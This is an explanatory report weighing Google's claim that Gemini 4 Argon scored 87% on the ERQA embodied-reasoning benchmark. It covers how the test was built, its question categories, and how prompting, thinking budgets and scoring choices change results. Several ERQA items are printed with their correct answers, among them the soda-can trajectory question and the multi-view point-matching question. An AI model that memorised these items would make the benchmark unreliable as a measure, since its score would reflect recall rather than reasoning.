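# Gemini 4 Argon's leading score on the ERQA embodied reasoning benchmark

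## What Google claimed and the background needed to judge it

On 13 October 2026, Google said that Gemini 4 Argon, then its newest general-purpose AI model, had outscored every other leading model on Embodied Reasoning Question Answering (ERQA), a test of reasoning about the physical world. Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, made ERQA, which is a public set of 400 multiple-choice questions about images of physical scenes. The claim is one sentence in Kanishka Rao's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (2026), a post on Google's developer blog: "Using pure reasoning, Argon scores 87%, outperforming every other frontier model."

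An accuracy of 87% on 400 questions means about 348 right answers. The rest of the sentence is less precise. "Frontier model" is the industry's term for the most capable current general models, and there is no agreed list of them. "Pure reasoning" suggests that Argon worked from the images and its own thinking, without software tools, though Rao does not define the phrase. The sentence also includes no margin of error or number of runs.

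Rao names no rival in the text. The comparison is in a chart that Google posted as an image directly under the sentence. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI models, reports a search of the text of four Google documents about Argon, including the robotics post, for nine strings from rivals' names. The search found none. A text search is easy to repeat, so the machine authorship matters little here.

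Google gave the rivals' scores only in an image, so Argon's score gets repeated without them. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Google's main launch post, gives the 87% but no other model's result. A chart also supports comparison only with the models it shows, and Google does leave out strong ones. The Stochastic Parrot found that the launch post's table of general benchmarks included three rivals but not Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 67.04 to Argon's 68.90 on the Vals Index, an outside ranking.

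### Argon and Google's robot models

Google had introduced Argon two weeks earlier, on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense", a summary that did not mention robots. Google first gave access to a small group of testers who focused on cyber defense, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also had access. In its own *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company placed the model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on its index of general ability, compared with 30 for Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

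Google made Argon generally available on 13 October, the day of the ERQA claim, and announced it in a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the release followed "months of delays". Because ERQA is public, outsiders who doubt the 87% have since been able to pay for access to Argon and test it on the same 400 questions.

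Google's phrase "every other frontier model" can only refer to the field as it stood in mid-October. By 3 December the Gemini 4 family also included Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, according to *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, an aggregator of product news.

Google has separate models for robots, listed under "Specialized models" in the menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page. The two main lines have easily confused names. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the July versions of both. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") observes the room, talks with people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2 turns camera input and a person's requests into motor control. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) likens the ER model to a "high-level brain" that leaves movement to another model.

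A pilot at Mercedes-Benz used this division of labor. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, a Chinese news report, the ER model followed the whole task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands of a humanoid robot that sorted metal brackets for a car production line. Parada (2026) announced the newer movement model on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, though Google did not disclose the number of trials. Argon has no role in 宋's account.

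Argon is much closer to the ER line than to the models that produce movement. Argon and ER 2 both accept text, images, video and sound, and output only text. They differ in how they were trained. ER 2 is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's smaller and faster class, with extra training data on embodied reasoning tasks, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Rao, whom Parada lists as a member of the robotics team, calls Argon a "general-purpose physical reasoning model", but Google sells the same model for coding and legal work.

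According to the announcement, Argon, a general-purpose model, ranks first on a test where Google already had a specialist model, ER 2. In July, Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 was the most accurate of the models they compared on several measures, including ERQA. Rao does not make clear whether the "frontier" models that Argon beat include ER 2.

### The vocabulary, with a fallen mug

One of Rao's demonstrations is simple enough to illustrate the definitions. A robot arm has to stand up a mug that has fallen over on a table and put a crumpled napkin inside it.

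*Embodied reasoning* means working out where things are, how they move and what an action would do. A robot handling a mug, for example, has to work out which way the opening points and whether gripping the rim and turning its wrist would leave the mug on its base or upside down.

Argon and ER 2 are *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Given a photograph of the table, a VLM can describe the mug's position and propose a plan, but it can't move the mug by itself. Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026) gives Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, as an early example. PaLM-E wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model on the robot translated them into motion.

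A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is trained on robot data to turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Google made the first one, RT-2, in July 2023 by training PaLM-E to do the smaller model's job as well. Lee gives an example of RT-2's output, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in which three numbers set the gripper's position, three set its angle and the last sets how far it opens. After each row of numbers, the arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture and the model produced another row, sometimes dozens of times for one task. To get the training data, people steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 are VLAs.

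A *policy* is the program or model that chooses a robot's next movement based on what the robot senses. RT-2 was a policy on its own, while PaLM-E formed one only in combination with its smaller partner. For the mug, the policy was Argon plus a *harness*, the software around a model: its prompts, tools, memory and the commands through which it acts.

The harness did a good deal of the work. Rao published the prompt, and it shows a loop that runs roughly like this:

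1. A camera on the robot's wrist takes a picture. The harness draws a grid over it with a line every 2 centimeters and labels the lines with their coordinates. It also marks the point where the fingers will meet, the width of the open jaws and the direction of the object's long axis.
2. Argon writes a one-sentence observation and then a command from a fixed list, with numbers filled in. A grasp command, for instance, takes a position in three dimensions and two angles.
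3. The harness carries out the command on the arm. Some commands include their own sensing, such as one that moves the gripper until it touches something.
4. A new picture arrives and Argon chooses again. The prompt offers a coarse approach with 2 to 4 calls to the model, and a fine one with 8 to 20. If a grasp fails, it instructs Argon to look again and recover.

Argon therefore wrote text, as in a conversation, and ordinary code turned the text into motion, whereas a VLA would have output joint movements. This lets a model with no robot output control a robot, but any result depends on both the model and the code. If the picture had no grid, the same model would have to estimate the coordinates from the image alone.

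Rao classifies the mug task as *zero-shot* control, which means that the model attempted it without training or worked examples for it. The prompt still gave the model plenty of help by explaining how the axes run, suggesting sequences of commands and giving a sample call for each one. Rao shows the result in a video but gives no success rate.

### What a question can test about the mug, and what needs a robot

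In ERQA, a model sees images and a question and picks an answer, with no robot involved. The table splits the mug job into stages and pairs each with an example question that would suit such a test. These questions do not come from ERQA.

| Stage of the job | A question that could test it | What only an attempt can test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the mug | Which way does the opening point? | Giving its position closely enough for the fingers to reach it |
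| Choosing a grip | Which of four marked points is the best place to hold it? | Whether the fingers fit there and the mug does not slip |
| Turning it | If the wrist rotates this way, how will the mug end up? | Whether the arm can make that turn, and at what speed and force |
| Setting it down | Is there free space to the left of the napkin? | Letting go at the moment of contact without tipping it |
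| Checking the result | Does this picture show the finished task? | Noticing a failure in time and putting it right |

The middle column is a large part of the job, which is the best reason to care about an ERQA score. A robot that misjudges which way the opening points will fail however well its motors work, and in Google's arrangement the ER model makes those judgments before the VLA moves anything. A harness like the one for the mug ties the score more closely to the physical task, because it breaks the task into a series of pictures that each require a decision.

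Even so, the multiple-choice format makes the decision easier than it was in the mug task, because the right answer is among the options. With the mug, Argon had to supply the coordinates and angles itself, and each command changed the scene it faced next. A wrong grasp can roll the mug out of reach, whereas a wrong answer on ERQA affects only one of the 400 questions.

Judging progress from video is also a separate skill, although it involves no movement. Hansen and Xu had models watch videos of tasks and say how far along each one was, in five bands of 20 percentage points. ER 2, which they had just reported as the leader on ERQA, did better than the competing frontier models they tested. Its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with the 20% that guessing would give if the five bands were equally common. Hansen and Xu also wrote that "accurate spatial reasoning is not enough" for robots, because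 a robot has to decide quickly while the world keeps moving, which an exam does not require.

### The questions to ask of the claim

Whether Argon leads on ERQA is a separate question from whether it is the best model for a robot, and it makes sense to verify the score before asking what it predicts.

1. What do the 400 questions cover, and how did Google DeepMind write them and fix the right answers?
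2. How did Google get from Argon's replies to 87%? The prompt, the time allowed for thinking and the use of tools can all change a model's score, and "pure reasoning" covers only some of that.
3. Which models are on the chart, did they take the test under the same conditions as Argon, and how do Google's earlier models compare?
4. Is the lead larger than the error? On 400 questions a single answer is worth a quarter of a percentage point, so a gap of a point or two comes down to a handful of questions.
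5. Do Argon and its rivals finish in the same order when they control robots?
6. If a model answers correctly and the mug still ends up on the floor, what went wrong in between?

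## What an ERQA question asks and how the test was built

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team introduced ERQA in March 2025 in *Gemini Robotics*, the technical report that also launched the first models in Google's two robot lines. Before presenting those models, the team wanted to measure how well Gemini 2.0, then Google's main general-purpose model, already understood physical scenes.

Kanishka Rao, who announced Argon's 87%, and Carolina Parada are among the report's authors. So the same company, and some of the same people, decided what counts as embodied reasoning, wrote the answer key and now report that a Google model ranks first. The test is public, so outsiders can at least dispute individual answers.

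### Why the team wanted another visual test

The team thought existing tests of vision-language models mostly measured single skills, such as recognizing an object, counting or finding where something is. A robot has to combine these skills, as in the example of the fallen mug. The team designed ERQA to test capabilities it judged "likely required by an embodied agent".

The team also ran its models on RealworldQA and BLINK, two older tests of spatial and image understanding, and found ERQA the hardest of the three. No model in that comparison got half the ERQA questions right when it answered directly. That left plenty of room to tell models apart, but low scores can't establish that a test measures the right thing, because confusing questions also lower scores.

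### Where the pictures and answers came from

The team took some of the pictures itself and drew the rest from five existing collections. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings of robots from many laboratories, and the UMI data comes from people working with handheld grippers. The other three (MECCANO, HoloAssist and EGTEA Gaze+) are first-person videos of people doing manual tasks such as assembling a toy or cooking.

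Sources disagree about what the pictures show. *ERQA+*, a paper in which the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presents a successor test, says most of them are general scenes such as streets, with only a few from the viewpoint of a robot or a person at work. That is hard to reconcile with the five collections. *ERQA*, in the documentation for the model benchmarking tool EvalScope, instead describes the pictures as first-person views from robot manipulation. The published questions fit neither description, since some involve robot grippers and others are about a handrail or four sinks. Google gave no count of pictures by source, but its own photographs could explain much of the everyday material.

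According to EvalScope, ERQA has 630 images, with 1 to 16 per question. The Gemini Robotics Team reports that 28% of the questions, or 112, have more than one image. The other 288 have one each, so the remaining 342 images average about three per multi-image question. The team noted that multi-image questions tend to be harder because the model has to match things across images.

Image resolution also varies, from 200 by 150 pixels to 3072 by 4080. In the smallest image, a narrow gap between a gripper and an object may be only a pixel or two wide.

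The ERQA team wrote only this about the answers: it "manually labeled all questions" to ensure that they were correct and of good quality. It did not report how many people labeled each question or how often they agreed. The FlagEval Team gave more detail about its checks for ERQA+. Annotators tried each draft question on six small models and kept it only if at least two got it wrong, and two rounds of human review followed. The team then gave GPT-5-mini the questions without the pictures and threw out those it could guess. Without this filter, a model can get some questions right by common sense alone. Google reported no such filter for ERQA, so an unknown share of its 400 questions may be answerable without the picture.

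The FlagEval Team also warned that models may have seen ERQA's older images in training. Google had said that only images, not questions, came from the existing collections. But the questions have been public since March 2025, a year and a half before Argon's release, and some appear with their answers in other people's documents.

An experiment by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory Agent*, gives a rough idea of how much practice on ERQA can raise a model's score. They had four of Alibaba's Qwen models attempt half of the test, see the right answers and write down general lessons. Each model then took the other half with the most useful lessons in its prompt. Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 percentage points with no change to the models themselves, which is only 10 to 16 more right answers out of about 200. Some of the gain probably isn't specific to ERQA, since the lessons also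 raised one model's score on a different spatial test. The experiment is not evidence that Argon trained on ERQA questions.

### The format and the eight categories

Each item has one or more pictures, a short question and up to four lettered options, one of them correct. Many of the pictures have colored dots, arrows or lines drawn on them, so the question can refer to "the red point" without describing it.

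Blind guessing would get 25% of four-option questions right. The FlagEval Team objected that many ERQA questions have only two options, usually yes and no, where guessing gets 50%. The team's own test, ERQA+, has few questions that are so easy to guess and many that require ordering, matching or counting. Every model the team tested scored lower on ERQA+ than on ERQA. Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, fell from 36% to 15%, and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 57% to 35%, though the ERQA+ questions are also harder in other ways.

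The Gemini Robotics Team published the number of questions in each category but did not define the categories, so the last column of the table is inferred from the category names and published examples.

| Category | Questions | Share | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 84 | 21% | How objects and their parts are arranged, and how one moves when another does |
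| Action reasoning | 72 | 18% | Which movement would bring about a stated result |
| Trajectory reasoning | 66 | 16.5% | What would happen if a robot followed a path drawn on the picture |
| State estimation | 55 | 13.75% | The present condition of an object or robot |
| Task reasoning | 38 | 9.5% | How close a job is to being finished |
| Multi-view reasoning | 37 | 9.25% | Which point in one picture matches a point in another |
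| Pointing | 34 | 8.5% | Which marked spot fits a description |
| Other | 14 | 3.5% | No published definition or example |

Zhang and colleagues printed one question from each of the seven named categories. In their spatial reasoning example, someone holding one part of an object wants to know how another part, marked in purple, will move if they turn the held part clockwise. The options are extend, retract, stay still or rotate, and the right answer is retract. This question depends on how a mechanism turns rotation into sliding, so the spatial category covers more than left and right.

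The example for action reasoning is a question about how a robot should push a bar toward a Coke can. The correct answer is "forward and right", but the options also include "right", which a model would pick if it noticed the sideways distance and misjudged the depth. A similar question in Google's report, about how to move a wrench toward a screw, includes "none of the above" as an option, which makes it harder to answer by elimination.

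The trajectory example has a yellow line drawn near a pumpkin basket, and the question is what a gripper following the line will do. In one option the gripper pushes the basket, and in the other three it grabs the lid and moves it right, left or down, so the main task is to work out the line's direction.

State estimation questions can be much simpler. The example is a yes-or-no question about whether a robot's left gripper is touching the strap of a red dress, and the answer is no. The only difficulty is visual, because a gripper just in front of a strap can look as if it is touching it.

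One task reasoning question shows four pictures of a robot that is supposed to move a pillow to the right, and the model has to choose the one closest to completion. The answer is the fourth, which a model could also choose by assuming that the last picture is the latest. A check with small models might have exposed this kind of shortcut.

In the pointing example, the model has to say which of four colored dots is on the upper surface of the lower part of a handrail. It has to find the lower part first and then its upper surface, but the dots are already there. With the mug, Argon had to produce the coordinates itself.

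Another ERQA question, which Zhang and colleagues printed without its category, comes closer to that. It sets the corners of the picture at 0, 0 and 1000, 1000 and asks for the crampon, a spiked plate that climbers strap to a boot. Each option is a box given as four numbers. As printed, the question does not specify whether the horizontal or the vertical coordinate comes first. The Qwen model that answered correctly put the vertical first, as Gemini does, according to the Gemini Robotics Team. If the horizontal comes first, the correct box falls elsewhere in the picture and one of the wrong boxes falls just above the crampon. Gemini models may therefore have a small advantage on questions of this type, though Google has not published how many there are.

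Zhang and colleagues also listed the basic abilities each category requires, which is a way to check whether ERQA goes beyond single skills. For spatial, trajectory and action reasoning, they included mental simulation, which means predicting what an imagined action would do. Those three categories hold 222 of the 400 questions, so more than half the test covers areas where Google found older tests lacking. They listed only one ability for state estimation, recognizing an attribute, and that category is much like the older tests.

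The overall score also doesn't show how Argon did in each category. At 87%, Argon got about 52 questions wrong, which is more than the 37 multi-view questions in the test. It is unlikely to have failed all 37, but the overall score alone can't rule that out, and a robot with several cameras would depend on multi-view reasoning.

### One picture: the soda can and the steps

The first question in the dataset is in the trajectory reasoning category. Its picture shows a soda can, some wooden steps and a yellow line. The question is what will happen if the yellow robot gripper follows the line.

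- A. The robot puts the soda on the steps.
- B. It moves the soda in front of the steps.
- C. It moves the soda to the very top of the steps.
- D. It picks up the can and moves it up.

The Gemini Robotics Team published Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental's written reasoning for this question, which describes the picture well enough for a reader to follow.

1. The model has to find both ends of the line. A green circle around the can marks the start, and a purple circle on the first step marks the end. The question does not explain the circles.
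2. It has to read the shape of the path. The line goes up from the can and then curves toward the steps, which suggests lifting and carrying.
3. It has to supply something that the line leaves out. The line gives the gripper's position but not when the fingers close or open. The model has to assume that they close on the can at the start and let go at the end.
4. It has to work out where the end point is in depth. Only then can it choose between a can on the first step and a can on the surface in front of it.

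The answer is A. Option D correctly describes the first half of the movement, so a model that stops reading the line too early will choose it. A model could choose B by misjudging depth, because the edge of a low step and the surface just in front of it can appear in almost the same place in a flat picture. Option C gives the right destination but the wrong height. Gemini got this question wrong when it had to answer immediately and right when it reasoned in writing first.

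The third step is the one a robot could not take for granted. An arm that followed the same line with its fingers open might knock the can over. The question does not depend on how firmly the fingers hold the can.

### Two pictures: matching the colored points

The multi-view example from Zhang and colleagues has two pictures. The model has to decide whether a red point in the second picture corresponds to the purple, yellow, blue or green point in the first, so it can't match the points by color. The answer is purple.

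The model first has to identify which part of which object the red point is on. It then needs things visible in both pictures, such as a table edge or a large object, to work out how the camera's position differs. It can then predict where the same part should appear in the first picture and compare the four points there with that prediction. Nearby features can help confirm the match. If the part was just to the left of a handle in one view, it should still be next to the handle in the other, though perhaps on the other side.

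The most natural mistake is to choose the point at the same place in the frame, such as the lower left if the red point was there. That works if the camera barely moved but not if it went around the table. A point on a similar-looking object, or on another part of the correct object, can also mislead a model that recognizes objects but does not track positions.

The Gemini Robotics Team demonstrated the same skill outside ERQA with two pairs of first-person pictures. In the first pair, a red point marked an object in someone's hand, and Gemini 2.0 found the object again although the rest of the view had changed considerably. In the second, it correctly reported that an orange point was no longer visible. The ERQA question has no option for a point that isn't visible, so the model can assume that a match exists. A robot comparing its head camera with its wrist camera can't assume that, because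 its own arm may block the view.

### What the format leaves out

ERQA leaves out several things that a robot has to deal with. The Gemini Robotics Team acknowledged most of them in the report that introduced the test, as needs of robots or as weaknesses of its models, but did not present them as gaps when it described the test.

- Continuous video. ERQA uses still pictures, at most 16 to a question, and someone has already chosen which moments to show. The team acknowledged that Gemini 2.0 could have trouble keeping track of spatial relationships across long videos. Google now has a separate measure for part of this: Hansen and Xu listed success detection, on images and on video, alongside ERQA.
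- Touch and force. The model judges contact by sight, as with the dress strap, and never has to decide how hard to grip. The team described an understanding of contact physics as a further requirement for controlling a robot, beyond embodied reasoning.
- Time pressure. ERQA's score is accuracy alone, so a slow answer earns as much as a fast one. The team wrote that large models are often too slow for real-time control. For its first VLA it used a smaller version of the ER model and cut the response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds.
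- Carrying out an action. The model selects a movement from a list and nothing moves. The team was open about the difference, and warned that Gemini's points and boxes might not be precise enough for fine robot control. It tested control in separate experiments.
- Recovering from a mistake. An ERQA question ends with the answer. In the team's robot experiments, by contrast, the model received new pictures and feedback as it went and could change its plan.

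A written test could cover recovery from failure to some extent. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) criticizes embodied reasoning tests for treating failure as the end of a task and for neglecting what nearby people intend to do. Its own test, ERIQ, covers both subjects with 6,052 multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions drawn from real robot trials. A model that passes such questions can diagnose a failed grasp in a picture but may not be able to recover from one.

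ERQA also tests little planning, although planning is a main part of the ER model's job in Google's robots. The pillow question asks how far a task has progressed, which is easier than deciding what to do next. ERQA+ has separate categories for breaking a goal into steps and for navigation. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model the FlagEval Team tested, did worst on planning, scoring 49% compared with 57% overall. On navigation alone, it got 8 of 23 questions right.

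## Running the test and the choices that change the score

Google fixed ERQA's questions, pictures and answer key, but whoever runs the test decides most of the rest. A run has five steps.

1. Load the questions, pictures and answer key, and keep the key from the model.
2. Put the pictures and text in order. In the question that matches a red point to one of four colored points, swapping the two pictures would make the question meaningless. The tester or the model's own software may also shrink large pictures at this stage.
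3. Prompt the model. The tester can add an instruction about how to answer, and chooses how long the model may think and whether it can use tools.
4. Find the chosen letter in the reply. This is easy if the reply is "C" and harder if it is three paragraphs that discuss all four options.
5. Count the letters that match the key and divide by 400.

The third step has the largest measured effects.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

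For *Gemini Robotics*, Google ran five models on ERQA twice in early 2025. In one run, the models picked an option directly. In the other, Google added "Reason step by step about the answer, and show your work" to each question to get a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. The last column shows the gain as a number of questions.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Extra right answers |
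|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 50.3% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 48.3% | 54.8% | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 40.5% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 50.5% | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.5% | 45.8% | 41 |

Every model improved when instructed to reason first, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked last when the models answered directly but passed GPT-4o mini when they reasoned first, so the instruction changed the ranking as well as the scores. Flash with the instruction also beat Pro without it, so comparing scores from different prompts could have reversed the order of Google's models.

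### How much thinking the tester allows

Newer models reason by default before they answer, and the tester controls how much, often by limiting the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* from Alibaba's Qwen team, both from late 2025, give ERQA scores at different reasoning settings. The Qwen team tested its own models and several rivals.

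| Model | More thinking | Little or none | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 42.0% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% | 45.8% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 50.3% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.8% | 28.0% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 52.5% | 51.3% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
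| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 47.3% | 41.3% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 41.8% | 28.3% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 54.8% | 47.0% | *Gemini Robotics 1.5* |

GPT-5's score fell by almost 24 points at its lowest reasoning setting, leaving it level with the smallest Qwen model, a far smaller model that was run with thinking on. The Qwen pairs isolate the effect of thinking less cleanly than the others because the thinking and non-thinking versions are separately trained models and the team ran them with different sampling settings.

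Google also tested a range of thinking budgets on a group of 15 benchmarks that includes ERQA. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 improved as its budget grew, and gained more on questions about images and video than on pointing tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much less with the same extra thinking. Giving two models equal budgets may therefore be unfair to a model that needs more thinking to reach its best score.

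### The same model in different hands

Thinking time doesn't explain all the differences between published scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 65.7% for GPT-5 and 62.9% for GPT-5 mini, both at high reasoning effort. Google got 59.0% and 57.3%, but lower scores were to be expected because it used the models' default setting, which OpenAI lists as medium. The Qwen team, however, ran GPT-5 mini at high effort, as OpenAI did, and got only 54.0%. That gap of nearly 9 points, or about 36 questions, must come from something else, such as the prompt, how the testers handled the pictures or how they read the answers. Neither OpenAI nor the Qwen team published enough detail to tell.

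Outside testers have also scored Qwen models below Alibaba's own figures. *Metric-Bench* (2026), a paper on judging distances indoors, reports 42.25% for Qwen3-VL 8B, while Alibaba reported 45.8% without thinking and 46.8% with it. In *LightNav-0* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.5%, also below both of Alibaba's results.

Six models, including GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have scores from both their developer and someone else, and the developer's score is higher for all six. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is under a point. Developers may know how to get the best results from their own models, and six older models are a small sample. Still, Argon's 87% is Google's own score, so an outside run seems more likely to come out below it than above.

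### Picture size

Shrinking ERQA's larger pictures can erase the detail a question depends on. If the longest side goes from 4080 pixels to 1024, for example, an 8-pixel gap between a gripper and a strap becomes 2 pixels wide. Sending full-size pictures costs more because the model has more to process.

There is no good measurement of how much image resolution affects ERQA scores. The closest evidence comes from V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. The Qwen team reported that tools for examining a picture more closely added about 5 points on V*, more than a larger model did. ERQA probably has fewer questions that depend on tiny details, so resolution should matter less there.

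### One run or several

A model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. The Qwen team used 0.7 for its larger non-thinking models and 1.0 for its small ones. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how models count features in pictures, warns that its thinking-mode scores come from single runs and may vary.

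Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, which covers an earlier model, says that the company averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. It used "pass@1", meaning that the model got one attempt at each question per trial. Averaging makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise it. Allowing two attempts and accepting either one would raise it a lot. With four options, blind guessing would then succeed 44% of the time instead of 25%.

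A score's decimals can indicate how a developer ran the test. A single run on 400 questions can only produce a percentage that is a multiple of 0.25. Every ERQA score in Google's two robotics reports fits that pattern after rounding, which is consistent with single runs. OpenAI's 62.9% for GPT-5 mini does not fit, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or scored a different number of questions. Argon's 87% has no decimals, so it can't be checked this way. If it came from one run and Google rounded it to a whole number, Argon got between 346 and 349 questions right.

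### Replies without a clear answer

A simple program that looks for the first capital letter from A to D will record A for a reply that begins "A robot following this line would" and ends by choosing C. To avoid this, *CounterCount* removed the model's reasoning and searched only the rest of the reply. For *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers, including the multiple-choice ones. A model can handle untidy replies, but it can also make mistakes. OpenAI found that the default AI grader for an instruction-following test often scored replies wrongly.

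Some replies contain no answer, for instance because the model reached its output limit while still reasoning. The limit was 16,384 tokens in *CounterCount* and 32,768 for most of the Qwen team's tests. The tester can count such a reply as wrong, replace it with a random guess, ask again or leave the question out. For example, a model with 348 right answers and 8 replies with no answer scores 87.0% if the tester counts the 8 as wrong and 88.8% if the tester leaves them out.

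Something like this may have happened in *Seeing Across Views* (2025), where one small Qwen model scored 43.11% on ERQA. A single run on 400 questions can't give that figure, but 172 right answers out of 399 would. The effect would be only a tenth of a point.

### What "pure reasoning" probably means

In Rao's post, "pure reasoning" most likely means that Argon could not use tools to run code, zoom in on a picture or draw on it. The phrase would distinguish the ERQA result from work elsewhere in the post where Argon does use tools. In one demonstration, it builds a simulation of a pedal bin and practices there before a four-legged robot steps on the real pedal.

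Google's past practice supports this reading. Google tested models without tools for the comparison in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, and its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* limits the comparison to models without additional tool calls, for fairness. The phrase could also mean that Argon had no special training for robots. Either way, it does not specify how long Argon could think, or whether Google took one answer per question or had Argon generate many and choose by vote.

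Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe what Google calls agentic vision, the kind of tool use that "pure reasoning" would exclude. ER 1.6, released in April 2026, preceded ER 2, and one of its uses was reading gauges in photographs taken by an inspection robot.

Reading a thermometer dial shows how the loop works. Suppose the needle is between the marks for 50 and 80 degrees. The model writes code to crop and enlarge that part of the picture, then looks at the result. It points to the two marks and the tip of the needle to get their coordinates, then writes more code to calculate how far the needle is from one mark to the other. If it is 40% of the way from 50 to 80, the reading is 50 + 0.4 × 30, or 62 degrees. Finally, the model uses general knowledge to interpret the number, including its unit. Without the loop, it has to estimate the proportion directly from the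 original picture.

ER 1.6 read 86% of instruments correctly without agentic vision and 93% with it, so agentic vision halved the errors. The improvement over older models was larger. ER 1.5, which did not support agentic vision, read 23% correctly, and Gemini 3.0 Flash read 67%. It is unclear whether Flash used agentic vision. According to one caption in the post, it was on for every model that supported it, but the chart with these figures labels only the 93% bar as using it.

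There is no reason to expect the same 7-point gain on ERQA, where it would amount to 28 questions. Zooming and arithmetic help with reading a gauge because the task is a measurement. Predicting what happens when a gripper follows a yellow line depends more on imagining the movement, and enlarging a small picture adds no detail. Graesser and Xu turned agentic vision off for all their other tests. If Google did the same for Argon, 87% may be slightly below what the model could score with tools. The comparison with rival models would be unfair only if they were tested under different rules.

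### What someone would need to repeat the result

The table lists the details that another tester would need, and whether the text of Rao's post includes them.

| Detail | Given for Argon? |
|---|---|
| Model | Yes, by name, without a version number |
| Test | Yes, with a link to ERQA, though not whether Google used all 400 questions |
| Tools | Partly, if "pure reasoning" means none |
| Prompt, including any instruction to reason | No |
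| Thinking level and output limit | No |
| Picture size and order | No |
| Temperature and number of runs | No |
| Method of finding the answer, and treatment of missing ones | No |
| Settings for the rival models | No |
| Argon's answer to each question | No |

The natural place to look for the missing settings is Argon's model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on the day of the claim. These cards are not always much help, though. For evaluation procedures, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) refers readers to the charts in the release post, where Hansen and Xu presented the ERQA result.

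The thinking level and the prompt are the most important missing details, because they changed earlier models' scores so much. If an outsider ran Argon at its default setting and got 82%, that would not refute Google's score, because OpenAI's and Google's runs of GPT-5 differed by a larger margin. An outsider who got 87% under several settings would have much stronger evidence than Google has published.

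## Comparing Argon with earlier Gemini models and with rivals

Google ran ERQA on seven models in February 2025 for the report that introduced the test. Developers and outside testers have since published many more scores, and the table lists the most useful ones for judging Argon's 87%. Most come from the developer's own report or web page. Three scores for general Gemini models come from BAAI, the Beijing academy that created ERQA+ and also tested models on the original ERQA. Where Google tested a model with and without chain of thought, the table gives the score with chain of thought, which was always higher.

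| Date | Model | Score | Setting | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.8% | Direct answer | Google |
| Feb. 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.3% | Direct answer | Google |
| Feb. 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.8% | Chain of thought | Google |
| Feb. 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.3% | Chain of thought | Google |
| Feb. 2025 | GPT-4o | 50.5% | Chain of thought | Google |
| Feb. 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 54.8% | Chain of thought | Google |
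| Aug. 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 44.3% | No reasoning level listed | OpenAI |
| Aug. 2025 | o4-mini | 56.5% | High reasoning | OpenAI |
| Aug. 2025 | o3 | 64.0% | High reasoning | OpenAI |
| Aug. 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | High reasoning | OpenAI |
| Sept. 2025 | GPT-5 | 59.0% | Default reasoning | Google |
| Sept. 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 54.8% | Thinking on | Google |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.8% | Thinking on | Qwen team |
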